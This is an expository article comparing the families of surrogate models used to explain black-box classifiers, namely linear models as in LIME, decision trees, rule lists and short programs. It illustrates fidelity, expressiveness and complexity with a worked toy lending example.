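# Choosing the family of explanations for black-box models: linear models, decision trees, rule lists and short programs compared

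## Explaining a black box with a simpler model

A machine-learning model is a function, learned from past cases, that gives an output for a new case, such as a diagnosis from a patient's record or a yes or no to a loan application. Many accurate models are too big to read. A random forest combines the votes of hundreds or thousands of decision trees, and a neural network may have millions of numerical weights. One way to explain such a model without looking inside it is to feed it inputs, record the outputs, and fit a much simpler model to those pairs. People who want to know how the original model behaves then read the simpler one.

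A black box is a model that one can query for outputs but whose inner workings play no part in the explanation. The term describes how the explainer treats the model, so it can apply even to a model that people can read. Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin (2016), in *Programs as Black-Box Explanations*, treated an ordinary decision tree as a black box so that they could compare the explanation with the tree itself. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) uses the term more narrowly, for models whose reasoning people cannot follow.

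The simpler model, called a surrogate, is fitted to the black box's outputs and shown as its explanation. The idea goes back at least to the mid-1990s, when Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described an algorithm that queries a trained neural network and grows a decision tree from its outputs. Surrogate training differs from ordinary training mainly in where the labels come from. For loan decisions, a surrogate tree learns from the black box's outputs for past applicants instead of from what happened to their loans. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for reasoning over tree explanations, makes this change in a couple of lines of code, by collecting the network's predicted labels and passing them, instead of the true ones, to a tree learner capped at depth three.

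Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, give several reasons to explain a model from its outputs alone. The builder can use whatever model is most accurate, and can replace it later without users having to learn a new kind of explanation. The explanation can also use different features from the model, such as words when the model uses word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words). They concede that a black box may be unacceptable where exact explanations are required for legal or ethical reasons.

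Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black box's outputs on a stated set of inputs. (In engineering simulation, the word means closeness to the physics.) Accuracy is how closely outputs match the truth, and a surrogate's fidelity and accuracy can differ. On a heart-disease data set, Craven and Shavlik's network was right on 84.5% of test examples and the extracted tree on 81.8%, while the two agreed on 94.1%. On data about promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, the network was right on 90.6% and the tree on 87.6%, but they agreed on only 85.7%. Since there are two classes, the tree must have been right and the network wrong on nearly 6% of the examples. These cases would be welcome in a classifier, but they are errors in an explanation, because a reader who trusts the tree will believe that the network gets them right.

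The required level of fidelity is also a choice. Most surrogate methods tolerate some disagreement with the black box, even on inputs used to build the surrogate. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) instead require the surrogate to reproduce the black box's output on every recorded observation and to be revised whenever a new observation contradicts it. They do not claim that the surrogate's structure matches the black box's reasoning. Two models with identical outputs but very different internals would get the same surrogate.

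### Four families and one lender

An explanation family is the set of models from which the surrogate is chosen, such as all trees of depth three or all weighted sums of at most five features. The surrogate can belong to a different class of model from the black box. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts this with pruning, which shrinks a model within its own class.

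To compare the usual families, suppose a lender's black box takes three yes-or-no facts about an applicant: whether they are young, have a guarantor (someone who has promised to repay if they cannot), and have savings. It approves young applicants if they have a guarantor and other applicants if they have savings, and it refuses everyone else. The people trying to explain it know none of this and can only submit applications.

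A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in leaves, each of which gives an output. Every input reaches exactly one leaf. The lender's behaviour takes a tree with four of them:

```
young?
  yes: guarantor?
         yes: approve
         no:  refuse
  no:  savings?
         yes: approve
         no:  refuse
```

A rule list is an ordered chain of if, else-if and else rules in which the first matching rule decides. Some authors call it a decision list. Here it needs three rules and a default:

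```
if young and guarantor: approve
else if young:          refuse
else if savings:        approve
else:                   refuse
```

The order of the rules matters. Read alone, the third rule seems to approve anyone with savings, which is wrong for young applicants. It is correct only because the first two rules already cover every young applicant. Guidotti and colleagues suggest that rule lists may therefore be harder to interpret than rules that stand alone. The rules in a rule set are unordered, and each is meant to be read by itself ("if young and guarantor, approve"; "if not young and savings, approve"). But two of them can match the same case with opposite outputs, so the set also needs a way to resolve conflicts.

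A short program is a size-limited expression built from logic, arithmetic and conditions, and in richer languages from loops and variables as well. Singh and colleagues use a language with *and*, *or* and *not*, addition, subtraction and multiplication, constants, the features of the case, and if-then-else, but without loops, recursion or variables. In that language the lender fits on one line, in Python's word order:

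```
guarantor if young else savings
```

The remaining family is the linear surrogate, a weighted sum of a few features, sometimes compared with a threshold. A reader takes from it the sign and the size of each feature's contribution. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) includes a linear model in its comparison of tree surrogates precisely because it rests on a fundamentally different structure and set of assumptions. For the lender a linear surrogate can only approximate. No choice of weights and threshold gets every kind of applicant right, though this one comes close:

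```
approve if 2*guarantor + savings + young >= 3
```

Each family has its own measure of size, and these measures do not convert into one another. People measure a tree by its depth or number of leaves, a linear model by its number of non-zero weights, a rule list by its number of conditions, and a program by the number of nodes in its expression tree (four for the lender's program, counting the conditional and the three features). Guidotti and colleagues think that whether a tree or an equivalent set of rules is more complex can be very subjective. They have doubts even about counting conditions within a rule list, because one case may match the first rule while another has to be checked against all of them.

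### Local and global surrogates

A global surrogate approximates the black box on all inputs, while a local surrogate approximates it near one instance. The choice between them is separate from the choice of family. *ReasonX*, for example, fits decision trees either to the whole data set or to generated points near one instance.

The argument for explaining a model locally, near a single input, is that a complex model may have no global surrogate that is both readable and faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. Its vocabulary alone rules out a short, accurate summary of the whole model, but it is easy to explain why it classifies "This is not bad." as positive. Ribeiro and colleagues also argue, in a companion paper, that global fidelity implies local fidelity, but not the reverse.

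The lender example shows how much the two can differ. One applicant, Ana, is young, has a guarantor and has no savings. We measure another applicant's closeness to her as the share of these three facts on which they match.

| Young | Guarantor | Savings | Black box | Linear surrogate | Closeness to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | approve | approve | 1 |
| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve | 2/3 |
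| yes | no | no | refuse | refuse | 2/3 |
| no | yes | no | refuse | refuse | 2/3 |
| yes | no | yes | refuse | refuse | 1/3 |
| no | yes | yes | approve | approve | 1/3 |
| no | no | no | refuse | refuse | 1/3 |
| no | no | yes | approve | refuse | 0 |

If all eight kinds of applicant count equally, the linear surrogate has a fidelity of seven in eight, or 87.5%. If they are weighted by closeness to Ana, its fidelity is 100%, because its single mistake is on Ben, the applicant who differs from her in everything and so gets no weight. A linear surrogate fitted near Ben would instead put the double weight on savings, and its single mistake would be on Ana. The two explanations could seem to describe different lenders. Ribeiro and colleagues list this among the difficulties of the approach. A flexible model may use one feature differently depending on the others, so local explanations may be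 inconsistent with each other.

A local surrogate needs a statement of where it applies. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting how the neighbourhood is defined, the fraction of test cases with an acceptable local fit, and where local and global surrogates disagree.

### What the fitting minimises

Most of these methods can be written as one optimisation problem. In the notation of Singh and colleagues it is

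$$\hat{p} = \underset{p \in \mathcal{P}}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, p, Z, \Pi_x) + \Omega(p)$$

In words: among all the surrogates *p* in the family *P*, choose the one with the smallest sum of misfit and complexity. The black box is *f* and the case to be explained is *x*. The same three authors had set up the problem this way in the paper that introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, where the family goes by the letter *G*. That paper is Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), *Why Should I Trust You?*

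*Z* is a collection of perturbations, altered copies of *x* that the explainer uses to query the black box near *x*. For text, LIME makes these copies by deleting words. Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* gives the example of a spam filter classifying the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". In the copies shown there, the filter's probability of spam is 0.99 whenever "channel!" is present and 0.17 whenever it is deleted, regardless of the other words. The surrogate therefore gives "channel!" a large weight and the other words listed zero weight.

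The closeness weights, Π<sub>x</sub>, set how much each perturbation counts. In the spam example, a copy with one of its seven words removed has weight 6/7, about 0.86. LIME usually uses an exponential kernel, exp(−D²/σ²), where *D* is the distance from *x* and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. Molnar considers choosing the neighbourhood the method's biggest problem on tabular data. Nobody has a good way to find the right width, and changing it can reverse the sign of a feature's effect.

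The loss, *L*, measures the disagreement between *f* and *p* on *Z*, with each perturbation weighted by its closeness. For numerical outputs, LIME adds up the weighted squared differences; for yes-or-no outputs, one could use the weighted share of disagreements. Fidelity measures how closely *f* and *p* agree, and an evaluator can test it on points other than the perturbations used for fitting. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for instance, scores local surrogates by their root-mean-square error on 50,000 synthetic samples within a fixed radius of the case.

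Ω is the complexity penalty, which measures a surrogate's size. A soft penalty grows with depth or with the number of non-zero weights. *Context-Adaptive Inference* multiplies the penalty by λ, which sets how much extra misfit is acceptable for a smaller surrogate. In Ana's case, the one-node program `guarantor` disagrees with the black box about Ben, who has weight 0, and about one other kind of applicant, which has weight 2/3. The weights in the table add up to 4, so the loss is 1/6. The full program `guarantor if young else savings` has no loss but has three more nodes. If each node adds λ to the penalized loss, the full program scores better only when 3λ is less than 1/6, that is, when λ is below 1/18. Above that, Ana's explanation is that she got the loan because she has a guarantor, with no mention of her being young.

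A hard penalty caps the size of the explanation. Singh and colleagues set Ω to zero for expressions with fewer than eight nodes and to infinity for all others, which they note amounts to restricting the family to short programs. LIME caps the number of words in the same way. Molnar notes that in practice LIME minimises only the loss, and the user sets the maximum size in advance.

The family *P* is fixed before the fitting starts, and the minimisation compares only its members with each other. If *P* contains only linear models, the search returns the best linear surrogate for the lender, and its output does not show that an exact one-line program exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an explanation task by the questions to be answered, the class of admissible explanations and the measure of error, and calls the error of the best member of the class the residual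 risk. For linear surrogates of the lender, with all eight kinds of applicant counted equally, the residual risk is 1/8, and further queries cannot reduce it. A reader who concludes from the linear surrogate that the lender adds up points has mistaken a property of *P* for a fact about *f*. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting a restriction such as the one to linear models as an assumption rather than a finding.

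A richer family lowers the residual risk but also lets different explanations tie on loss. Around Ana, `guarantor and (young or savings)` also has zero loss, since it disagrees with the black box only on Ben. It has five nodes and the correct program has four, so the correct program happens to get the smaller penalty. If the two were the same length, they would score equally on the objective.

In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that any choice of family has drawbacks, as does any choice of the features an explanation may mention. For example, if a classifier labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no list of present and absent image patches can explain why. They suggested choosing among several families by measuring how faithful their explanations are to the black box, but left that for future work.

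### The 2016 argument for programs

*Programs as Black-Box Explanations* is a short position paper on which family to use. Its starting point was that methods for explaining black boxes had focused on sparse linear models (weighted sums with few non-zero weights), while researchers who built readable models from scratch had tried trees, rules, lists, sets and additive models. The argument can be divided into five premises, though the paper does not number them.

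1. No single existing family gives the needed trade-off between expressiveness (which input-output behaviours a family can represent within a given size) and readability.
2. Different users and different domains need different forms of explanation.
3. Programs can express all the other families, and mixtures of them.
4. Short programs stay readable.
5. A search can find a short program that fits the black box near the case.

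Singh and colleagues propose using programs to explain the local behaviour of black boxes. They compare this to decompiling, which recovers readable source code from compiled software.

They present the first premise as plain and the second as likely, and add that the trade-off had received little adequate study, except in one comparison of decision tables, trees and rules by Huysmans and colleagues. Their companion paper on model-agnostic interpretability covers the second premise in more detail. Someone trained in statistics may be able to read a Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables depend on which), while a lay reader finds a linear model more intuitive. People differ even more in how much detail they will accept. The paper cites a 2014 article by Freitas, which describes one case where 41 rules were considered overwhelming and another where a user patiently went through 29,050.

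The position paper supports the third premise with a general argument and a demonstration. The argument is that programs can represent anything a computer can compute. For the demonstration, its three authors used the much smaller language without loops or variables to rewrite by hand a decision tree, a linear model, and a published decision list and decision set for medical diagnosis, and found that most of them stayed readable. The paper bases its claim of readability on the observations that programming languages exist to express complex behaviour succinctly and that a growing number of people can read them. Program length can also be adjusted, so a beginner could get a short approximation and an expert a longer, more exact program.

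The fifth premise is based on a prototype that searches for programs by simulated annealing, which makes small random edits. Singh and colleagues used it to explain a decision tree, a random forest and a logistic regression on each of two public data sets, one of census records and one of hospital readmissions. They judged the resulting programs compact and readable, and left a richer language and a test with users to future work.

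## What each family can express, and at what length

Two premises of the 2016 argument concern expressiveness. The first is that no existing family is expressive enough while staying readable, and the second is that programs can express whatever the other families can. Expressiveness can refer to whether a family can represent a given function at all, or to how long that representation must be, which may be three lines or three million.

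When the inputs are a fixed number of yes-or-no features, decision trees, rule lists and logical programs can each express every yes-or-no function of those features. A tree can test every feature in turn and end in a separate leaf for each possible input. A rule list can give one rule to each input that the black box approves and refuse the rest by default, and a program can join the same rules with *or*. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) compares seven families, including trees, rule lists and neural networks, and all of them can express every such function. But twenty features make just over a million possible inputs, and nobody can read a tree with a million leaves. It is therefore more useful to compare trees, rules and logical programs by the length they need to express a given function.

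Linear surrogates, by contrast, cannot match some functions, whatever their weights and threshold. They can match 14 of the 16 functions of two yes-or-no features, but only 104 of the 256 functions of three. One of the 152 they cannot match is the lender's rule of approving young applicants who have a guarantor and other applicants who have savings.

### Why no weighted sum matches the lender

Four of the lender's eight kinds of applicant are enough for a proof. They are Ana, Ben and two others, called Cal and Dee here.

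| | Young | Guarantor | Savings | Lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| Cal | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| Dee | 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse |

Suppose a linear rule approves everyone whose score is at least *t*, and gets all four right. Ana and Ben each score at least *t*, so their scores total at least 2*t*. Cal and Dee each score less than *t*, so theirs total less than 2*t*. But each pair has youth, a guarantor and savings exactly once between them, so both totals equal the sum of the three weights, whatever the weights are. This is a contradiction, so no linear rule can get all four right.

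So every linear surrogate is wrong about at least one of these four. One mistake is enough, and it can fall on any of them:

```
2*guarantor + savings + young >= 3     wrong only about Ben
2*savings + guarantor - young >= 2     wrong only about Ana
2*savings + young + guarantor >= 2     wrong only about Cal
2*guarantor + savings - young >= 1     wrong only about Dee
```

Each rule is right for seven of the eight kinds of applicant. Two of the rules count youth in an applicant's favour and two count it against. Someone who wanted to know whether being young helps would therefore get opposite answers from surrogates with the same fidelity. In the lender's own decisions, youth helps applicants who have a guarantor but no savings, and hurts those who have savings but no guarantor.

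### Four more functions

The lender is a friendly case for trees and programs. Other functions suit other families, and the differences in length can be large.

| Function | Weighted sum | Tree | Rule list, before the default | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 features | 5 weights | 20 leaves | 10 rules of 3 conditions | 11 nodes |
| (A and B) or (C and D) | impossible | 7 leaves | 2 rules of 2 conditions | 7 nodes |
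| An odd number of 5 features | impossible | 32 leaves | 16 rules of 5 conditions | 17 nodes |
| A chain of four exceptions | 4 weights | 5 leaves | 4 rules of 1 condition | 9 nodes |

The tree sizes are the smallest possible, but the other columns give versions that work and may not be the shortest. A family can seem to need long explanations only because a formula was written clumsily. For example, Audemard and colleagues write a toy classifier for hollyhocks as a rule set with four rules and 14 conditions, and as a rule list with only five conditions. The rule set could also be written with five conditions, split between two rules: a plant counts as a hollyhock if it has deciduous foliage and heart-shaped leaves, or if it has deciduous foliage, large flowers and a light green stem.

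**At least 3 of 5.** A weighted sum and a program can both express this as `a+b+c+d+e >= 3`. A tree needs 20 leaves. The path to an approving leaf must find at least three yeses, since otherwise the untested features could all be no. If an input with exactly three yeses reaches an approving leaf, the path has found all three, so no other input with exactly three yeses can reach that leaf. There are ten such inputs, so the tree has at least ten approving leaves, and the same argument with noes gives at least ten refusing ones. A tree that tests the features in order and stops at the third yes or the third no has exactly 20. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, add that some path in any such tree has to test all five features, because the answers may alternate between yes and no.

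A rule set for "at least 3 of 5" also needs ten approving rules, one for each trio of features, by the same counting argument. A random forest can compute this function by majority vote with five trees, each testing a single different feature. With 21 such trees, an exact rule set needs 352,716 rules. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) proves more generally that no translation from random forests to rule sets of this kind keeps the length within a fixed polynomial of the forest's size.

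**(A and B) or (C and D).** Here the rules have the advantage. A set needs two of them, but a tree that finds A or B missing still has to check C and D, and it can arrive there by two routes:

```
A?
  yes: B?
         yes: approve
         no:  C?
                yes: D?
                       yes: approve
                       no:  refuse
                no:  refuse
  no:  C?
         yes: D?
                yes: approve
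                no:  refuse
         no:  refuse
```

The five lines that start with `C?` appear twice. Each further pair doubles the repetition. For ten pairs, ten rules are enough, but a tree needs at least 1,024 leaves that refuse, because 1,024 inputs have exactly one no in every pair and no two of them can share a leaf. Cooper and colleagues gave the complete truth table for the two-pair function to their own rule learner and to CART, a standard algorithm for growing trees. Their learner found the two rules, and CART needed a tree of depth four.

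No linear rule is exact, by the same proof as for the lender. The input with only A and B and the input with only C and D have the same sum as the input with only A and C and the input with only B and D. But `2*A + 2*B + C + D >= 4` is right on all 16 inputs except the one with only C and D.

The rule set gives no reason for a refusal except that no rule matched. Giving reasons would require a separate rule for every way of failing one condition in each pair ("not A and not C", "not A and not D", and so on). That takes four rules for two pairs and 1,024 for ten.

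The parity function outputs yes when an odd number of its features are yes. It is the standard hard case for trees and rules. Changing any one feature changes the output, so a leaf can only be right if the path to it has tested every feature. A tree for *n* features therefore has 2<sup>n</sup> leaves, and a rule set has half as many rules, each naming all *n* features. Linear rules also do badly. With two or three features, the best linear rule is right on three-quarters of the inputs.

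A language with arithmetic has a much shorter form, if a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0:

```
(0.5-a) * (0.5-b) * (0.5-c) * (0.5-d) * (0.5-e) < 0
```

Each yes makes one factor negative, so the product is negative exactly when the number of yeses is odd. The line has 21 nodes, and every further feature adds only four. Conditionals need slightly fewer nodes and no arithmetic. The expression `not b if a else b` is true when exactly one of *a* and *b* is true, and that whole expression can be the condition of another conditional, with *c* in place of *b*. For five features this takes 17 nodes. A tree can't do this, because each of its tests uses a single feature rather than a result computed from several.

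Cooper and colleagues use the parity function to show that two kinds of explanation can differ in length. For any input, changing a single feature is enough to change the output, but guaranteeing the output requires fixing every feature.

**A chain of exceptions.** Suppose a second lender works like this:

```
if bankrupt:         refuse
else if guarantor:   approve
else if in arrears:  refuse
else if savings:     approve
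else:                refuse
```

A decision tree of the same shape as the list has five leaves, so the two are about equally short in this example. A rule set needs only two rules, but each must include its own exceptions ("if savings and not bankrupt and not in arrears, approve"), and later rules have more of them. For a chain of 20 alternating rules, the list has 20 conditions and the equivalent rule set has 65. The original list can also be written as the program `not bankrupt and (guarantor or not arrears and savings)`.

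Perhaps surprisingly, a weighted sum is exact too:

```
savings - 2*arrears + 4*guarantor - 8*bankrupt >= 1
```

It works because each weight is larger than all the smaller ones put together, so the first rule that matches settles the sign. The same method turns any list with one condition per rule into a linear threshold. The last rule gets a weight of 1, and the weight doubles with each earlier rule, with a plus for approve and a minus for refuse. If a condition is negated, its weight counts when the condition is false. The linear model makes the same decisions as the list, but its weights are misleading. Bankruptcy looks eight times as serious as a lack of savings, when in fact no amount of savings makes up for it. In a list of 20 rules, the first weight would be 524,288.

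Not every linear threshold can be written as a rule list with one condition per rule. For example, "at least 3 of 5 features are true" is a linear threshold, but no such list can represent it. The first rule would have to decide the output from one feature, and no single feature is enough to decide it.

### Conditions per rule

Rivest introduced rule lists as "decision lists" in *Learning Decision Lists* (1987), describing them as a general pattern preceded by its exceptions. He classified them by *k*, the maximum number of conditions per rule, and proved that the lists for a given *k* can express every function that trees of depth *k* can, and some that those trees cannot.

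Any tree of depth *k* can be rewritten as a rule list with at most *k* conditions per rule. Each approving leaf becomes a rule whose conditions are the tests on the path to that leaf, and the list refuses by default. No path has more than *k* tests, so no rule has more than *k* conditions. The reverse is not always possible, because a tree of depth *k* has at most 2<sup>k</sup> − 1 tests and so can use at most that many features, while a list can use any number of features even when *k* is 1. For example, the second lender's list uses four features with one condition per rule, but a tree of depth one has only one test.

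Rivest also proved that rule lists with at most *k* conditions per rule can express every function that rule sets with the same limit can, whether the sets list approvals or refusals, and some functions that neither kind of set can. Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, found a false claim in his proof of the last part, but confirmed the theorem by proving a stronger result. Their example is a function that copies the first feature unless all the other features are yes, in which case it does the opposite. A list can express this function with at most two conditions per rule, however many features there are, while a rule set of either kind needs at least one rule that mentions every feature.

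These theorems limit the width of the rules, not their number. A list made from the 20-leaf tree for "at least 3 of 5" still has ten rules. One also learns little from them about how much one has to read to understand a single decision. To see why the second lender approves someone because of their savings, one has to know that the person is neither bankrupt nor in arrears, and a longer list would have more exceptions to rule out. Cooper and colleagues exclude rule lists from the families they call interpretable for this reason, along with linear classifiers and random forests. They require every decision, whether approval or refusal, to have a sufficient reason with at most *k* conditions. Trees of depth *k* meet this requirement, since the path to the leaf is such a reason.

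If every decision has a reason with at most *k* conditions, a rule set with at most *k*<sup>k</sup> rules describes all the approvals, however many features there are. For *k* = 2 the limit is four rules, and describing the refusals of "(A and B) or (C and D)" takes exactly four.

On 11 public data sets, Cooper and colleagues also trained rule sets that meet the requirement and compared them with CART trees of depth *k*. The sets usually had fewer than half as many rules as the trees had leaves. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, with *k* = 6, the averages were 6.4 rules and 51.4 leaves, with almost equal accuracy (66.5% and 67.0%). Some of the difference in size arises because the rules describe only one class, while the leaves describe both. On some data the shorter model was less accurate. For tic-tac-toe positions, with *k* = 6, the rule sets had 15 rules and were right 77.6% of the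 time, while the trees had about 34 leaves and were right 92.3% of the time.

### Short formulas and quick answers

Besides running an explanation on particular inputs, a reader may want to use it to find out whether anyone without a guarantor is ever approved, or whether a higher income could ever turn an approval into a refusal. Fast algorithms for answering such questions exist for some families but probably not for others.

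Darwiche and Marquis (2002), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, compare more than a dozen logical languages by length and convenience. They measure length by succinctness. Language A is at least as succinct as language B if every formula in B has an equivalent in A whose length is at most some fixed polynomial of the original's, even if that equivalent is hard to find. They measure convenience by which questions an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length.

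The map includes rule sets as formulas in disjunctive normal form, an *or* of *ands*. It omits trees but includes free binary decision diagrams, which are trees whose branches may merge again, provided no path tests the same feature twice. Merging removes the repetition that makes trees long. The two copies of the C-and-D subtree become one, and "at least 3 of 5" and parity on five features each take nine tests, whereas their trees need 20 and 32 leaves. Rule sets and diagrams are incomparable in length, because some functions are short as diagrams but very long as rule sets, and others are the reverse.

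Free combinations of *and*, *or* and *not*, which are close to the logical part of the 2016 program language, are at least as succinct as both rule sets and diagrams, but they are harder to analyze. Darwiche and Marquis consider eight kinds of question, and unless P = NP (which most computer scientists doubt), no algorithm answers any of them in polynomial time for such formulas in general. Rule sets have quick algorithms for three of the eight, such as whether any applicant gets approval. Diagrams have quick algorithms for six, including whether every applicant gets approval and how many kinds of applicant do. Darwiche and Marquis advise listing the questions one needs to ask, then choosing the most succinct language that has quick algorithms for them.

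Darwiche and Marquis's map compares languages by computation, not by how easily people can read them. They distinguish languages people can comfortably read and write from languages meant as the output of a compiler, and they remark that the most powerful languages of the second kind do not suit people at all.

Audemard and colleagues apply a similar test to classifiers, using nine questions about explanation and checking, such as whether raising a feature like income can ever count against an applicant. All nine have efficient algorithms for decision trees but are NP-hard for rule lists, rule sets, random forests and neural networks. By this standard, the families that express "(A and B) or (C and D)" more briefly than trees are no easier to analyze than a neural network of the same size.

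*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) helps place linear models by analysing how hard it is to answer three questions about a single case. In the table, "fast" means polynomial time. The other entries name degrees of difficulty, all of which are believed to rule out a fast algorithm.

| Question about one case | Tree | Linear threshold | Neural network |
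|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters the output? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees the output? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, thought to be harder still |
| With some features fixed, how many of the possible inputs get approval? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a linear threshold, the smallest change and the smallest reason can both be found easily by ranking the features by how much each supports the present output and working down from the top. Counting is hard because it is equivalent to counting the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit, but it is easy if the weights are small whole numbers. In a tree, counting only requires adding up the leaves, but the path to a leaf is not always the shortest reason. In the tree above, an applicant with A, C and D but not B goes through four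 tests, although C and D alone guarantee approval. Superfluous tests can be removed quickly one by one, which is why Audemard and colleagues can classify a related question as easy for trees. The result is a reason from which no further test can be removed, though a smaller one may exist.

Barceló and colleagues conclude that trees and linear models are both easier to question than neural networks, and that neither is better than the other in every respect. They note that the ranking depends on the questions chosen, and they do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach from single decisions to a model's overall logic.

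These results describe the worst case as formulas get longer, so they are less of a concern for a surrogate short enough to read, which mentions few features. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 possible inputs, and a computer can answer every question in the table by trying them all. The results matter more for long surrogates and for people who want to answer such questions about the black box itself.

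### Do programs contain the other families?

Singh and colleagues translate their decision tree by hand into nested conditionals that are about as complex as the diagram. They write their linear model both as an exact weighted sum and in a simpler form that behaves identically if the features are yes-or-no and a positive score means yes. In the lender example, `2*guarantor + savings + young >= 3` has nine nodes and can likewise be simplified to the equivalent `guarantor and (savings or young)`, which has five.

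The medical decision list has six rules and a default, and in plainer words it begins and ends like this:

```
if respiratory illness and smoker and age >= 50:  lung cancer
else if risk of depression:                       depression
else if BMI >= 0.2 and age >= 60:                 diabetes
...
else:                                             diabetes
```

Singh and colleagues observe that lists and sets look much the same as programs because people usually present them as pseudo-code. The readability of these two examples is therefore weaker evidence, since translating them into programs changed very little.

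The decision set consists of seven separate *if* rules, which don't always determine a single output. A 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a BMI value above 0.2 matches one rule for lung cancer and another for diabetes, and someone who matches no rule gets no output. To be a program, the set would have to specify what to do in both cases. Using the first matching rule and adding a default would do this, but it would also turn the set into a rule list.

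Programs built from arithmetic and if-then-else can express linear classifiers, decision trees and rule lists. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes nearly the same translation. Trees become nested conditionals, a rule list becomes a tree in which one branch of every test ends immediately, and a linear classifier becomes one conditional around a weighted sum. The paper also covers decision forests, which become weighted sums of trees. The resulting programs are short. With yes-or-no features, a tree with *L* leaves becomes a program of at most 3*L* − 2 nodes, and a linear rule with *m* weights takes at most 4*m* + 1. A rule list with *r* rules and *c* conditions in total takes 2*c* + *r* + 1.

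Mixtures are where programs have something to offer that no other family has. Suppose a third lender requires any three of five documents from young applicants, and savings from everyone else:

```
a+b+c+d+e >= 3 if young else savings
```

This has 14 nodes. A tree that joins the two cases has 22 leaves, because it must still write out "at least 3 of 5" in full. No linear rule is exact, because when an applicant has two of the documents and lacks two others, the case is the same as the original lender's, with the fifth document in place of the guarantor.

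The 2016 paper's general argument, that programs can represent anything a computer can compute, does not carry over to its own language. Without loops, recursion or variables, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, that is not a complete programming language. For a fixed number of yes-or-no features the restriction costs nothing in what the language can represent, since *and*, *or* and *not* already cover every function. It does cost length. Without variables, an expression that is needed in two places may have to be written out twice. Without loops, the program for parity grows with each feature, whereas this one stays the same length for any number of them:

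```
odd = False
for answer in answers:
    if answer: odd = not odd
```

Loops matter even more when inputs vary in size, as sentences do. A rule such as "more than half of the words are negative" has no loop-free form that works for sentences of every length, unless the count is already a feature.

A more awkward objection is that the prototype only returns programs with fewer than eight nodes, which rules out most of the example programs used to show that programs can express the other families. If every feature, constant and operator counts as a node, `age >= 50 and bmi >= 30` uses seven. "At least 3 of 5" uses 11, and would still use eight if one addition could take all five features at once. The six-rule medical list uses 35, of which its six conditionals and seven outputs make up 13. The limit also excludes some linear surrogates with five weights, an ordinary size for LIME.

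Defenders of the argument can reply that the cap is specific to the prototype. In the general formulation, the complexity penalty may count lines or measure the depth of the expression, and Singh and colleagues expected expert readers to get longer programs than beginners. Setting the cap at 35 nodes would admit the medical list, but it would no longer ensure readability, because it would also admit every other expression of 35 nodes, and few of them will be laid out as a tidy list of rules. The search would also have far more candidates to consider. It is plausible that programs contain the other families and that short programs stay readable, but the first premise requires longer programs than the second.

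Nor does a low cap guarantee readability. The second lender's chain of exceptions has nine nodes in its obvious form, and so just misses the limit. If comparisons may take yes-or-no values, as they can in Python, there is an equivalent with seven:

```
(guarantor or savings > arrears) > bankrupt
```

This version fits under the cap, but most people would need a moment to work out that `savings > arrears` means having savings and not being in arrears.

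## How linear, tree and rule explanations are fitted

A family may contain a short, exact surrogate that the fitting algorithm never finds, because the algorithm has the black box's outputs only for the inputs it queries and usually examines only some of the family's members. So a poor explanation may result from the family, the sampling or the search. More queries will help a tree whose lowest tests are based on only a few cases, but they will not help a linear surrogate match the lender.

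### Linear surrogates: LIME

LIME makes each altered copy of a text or image by randomly choosing how many words or image patches to keep, and then which ones. It queries the black box on these copies, weights each copy by its closeness to the original, and fits the linear surrogate in two steps.

1. It selects at most *K* words or patches with the Lasso, a form of least squares that charges for the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to zero.
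2. It refits the weights of the selected ones by weighted least squares without that charge.

The reader receives up to *K* words or patches, each with a signed weight, usually as a bar chart. Ribeiro and colleagues used the Lasso as a shortcut, because finding the best *K* parts directly is intractable in general. Exact solvers have improved since then, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes one that handles problems with up to 100,000 features. Most of LIME's running time is spent querying the model. With 5,000 copies, explaining one output took under three seconds on a laptop for a 1,000-tree random forest and about ten minutes for an image network.

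For tables of numbers, LIME first divides each feature into ranges. In an example from *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), the explanation gives a weight to "feature 3 is between 1.5 and 7.8" rather than to feature 3 itself. If the black box's output changes inside a range, the explanation cannot show where.

When the black box is linear, LIME's weights mean roughly what a reader would expect. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves that for tables the weights are, on average, proportional to the black box's coefficients. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that for text each word's weight is about 1.36 times its coefficient in the black box multiplied by its TF-IDF value, which measures how often the word occurs in the document and is lower for words that are common in other documents.

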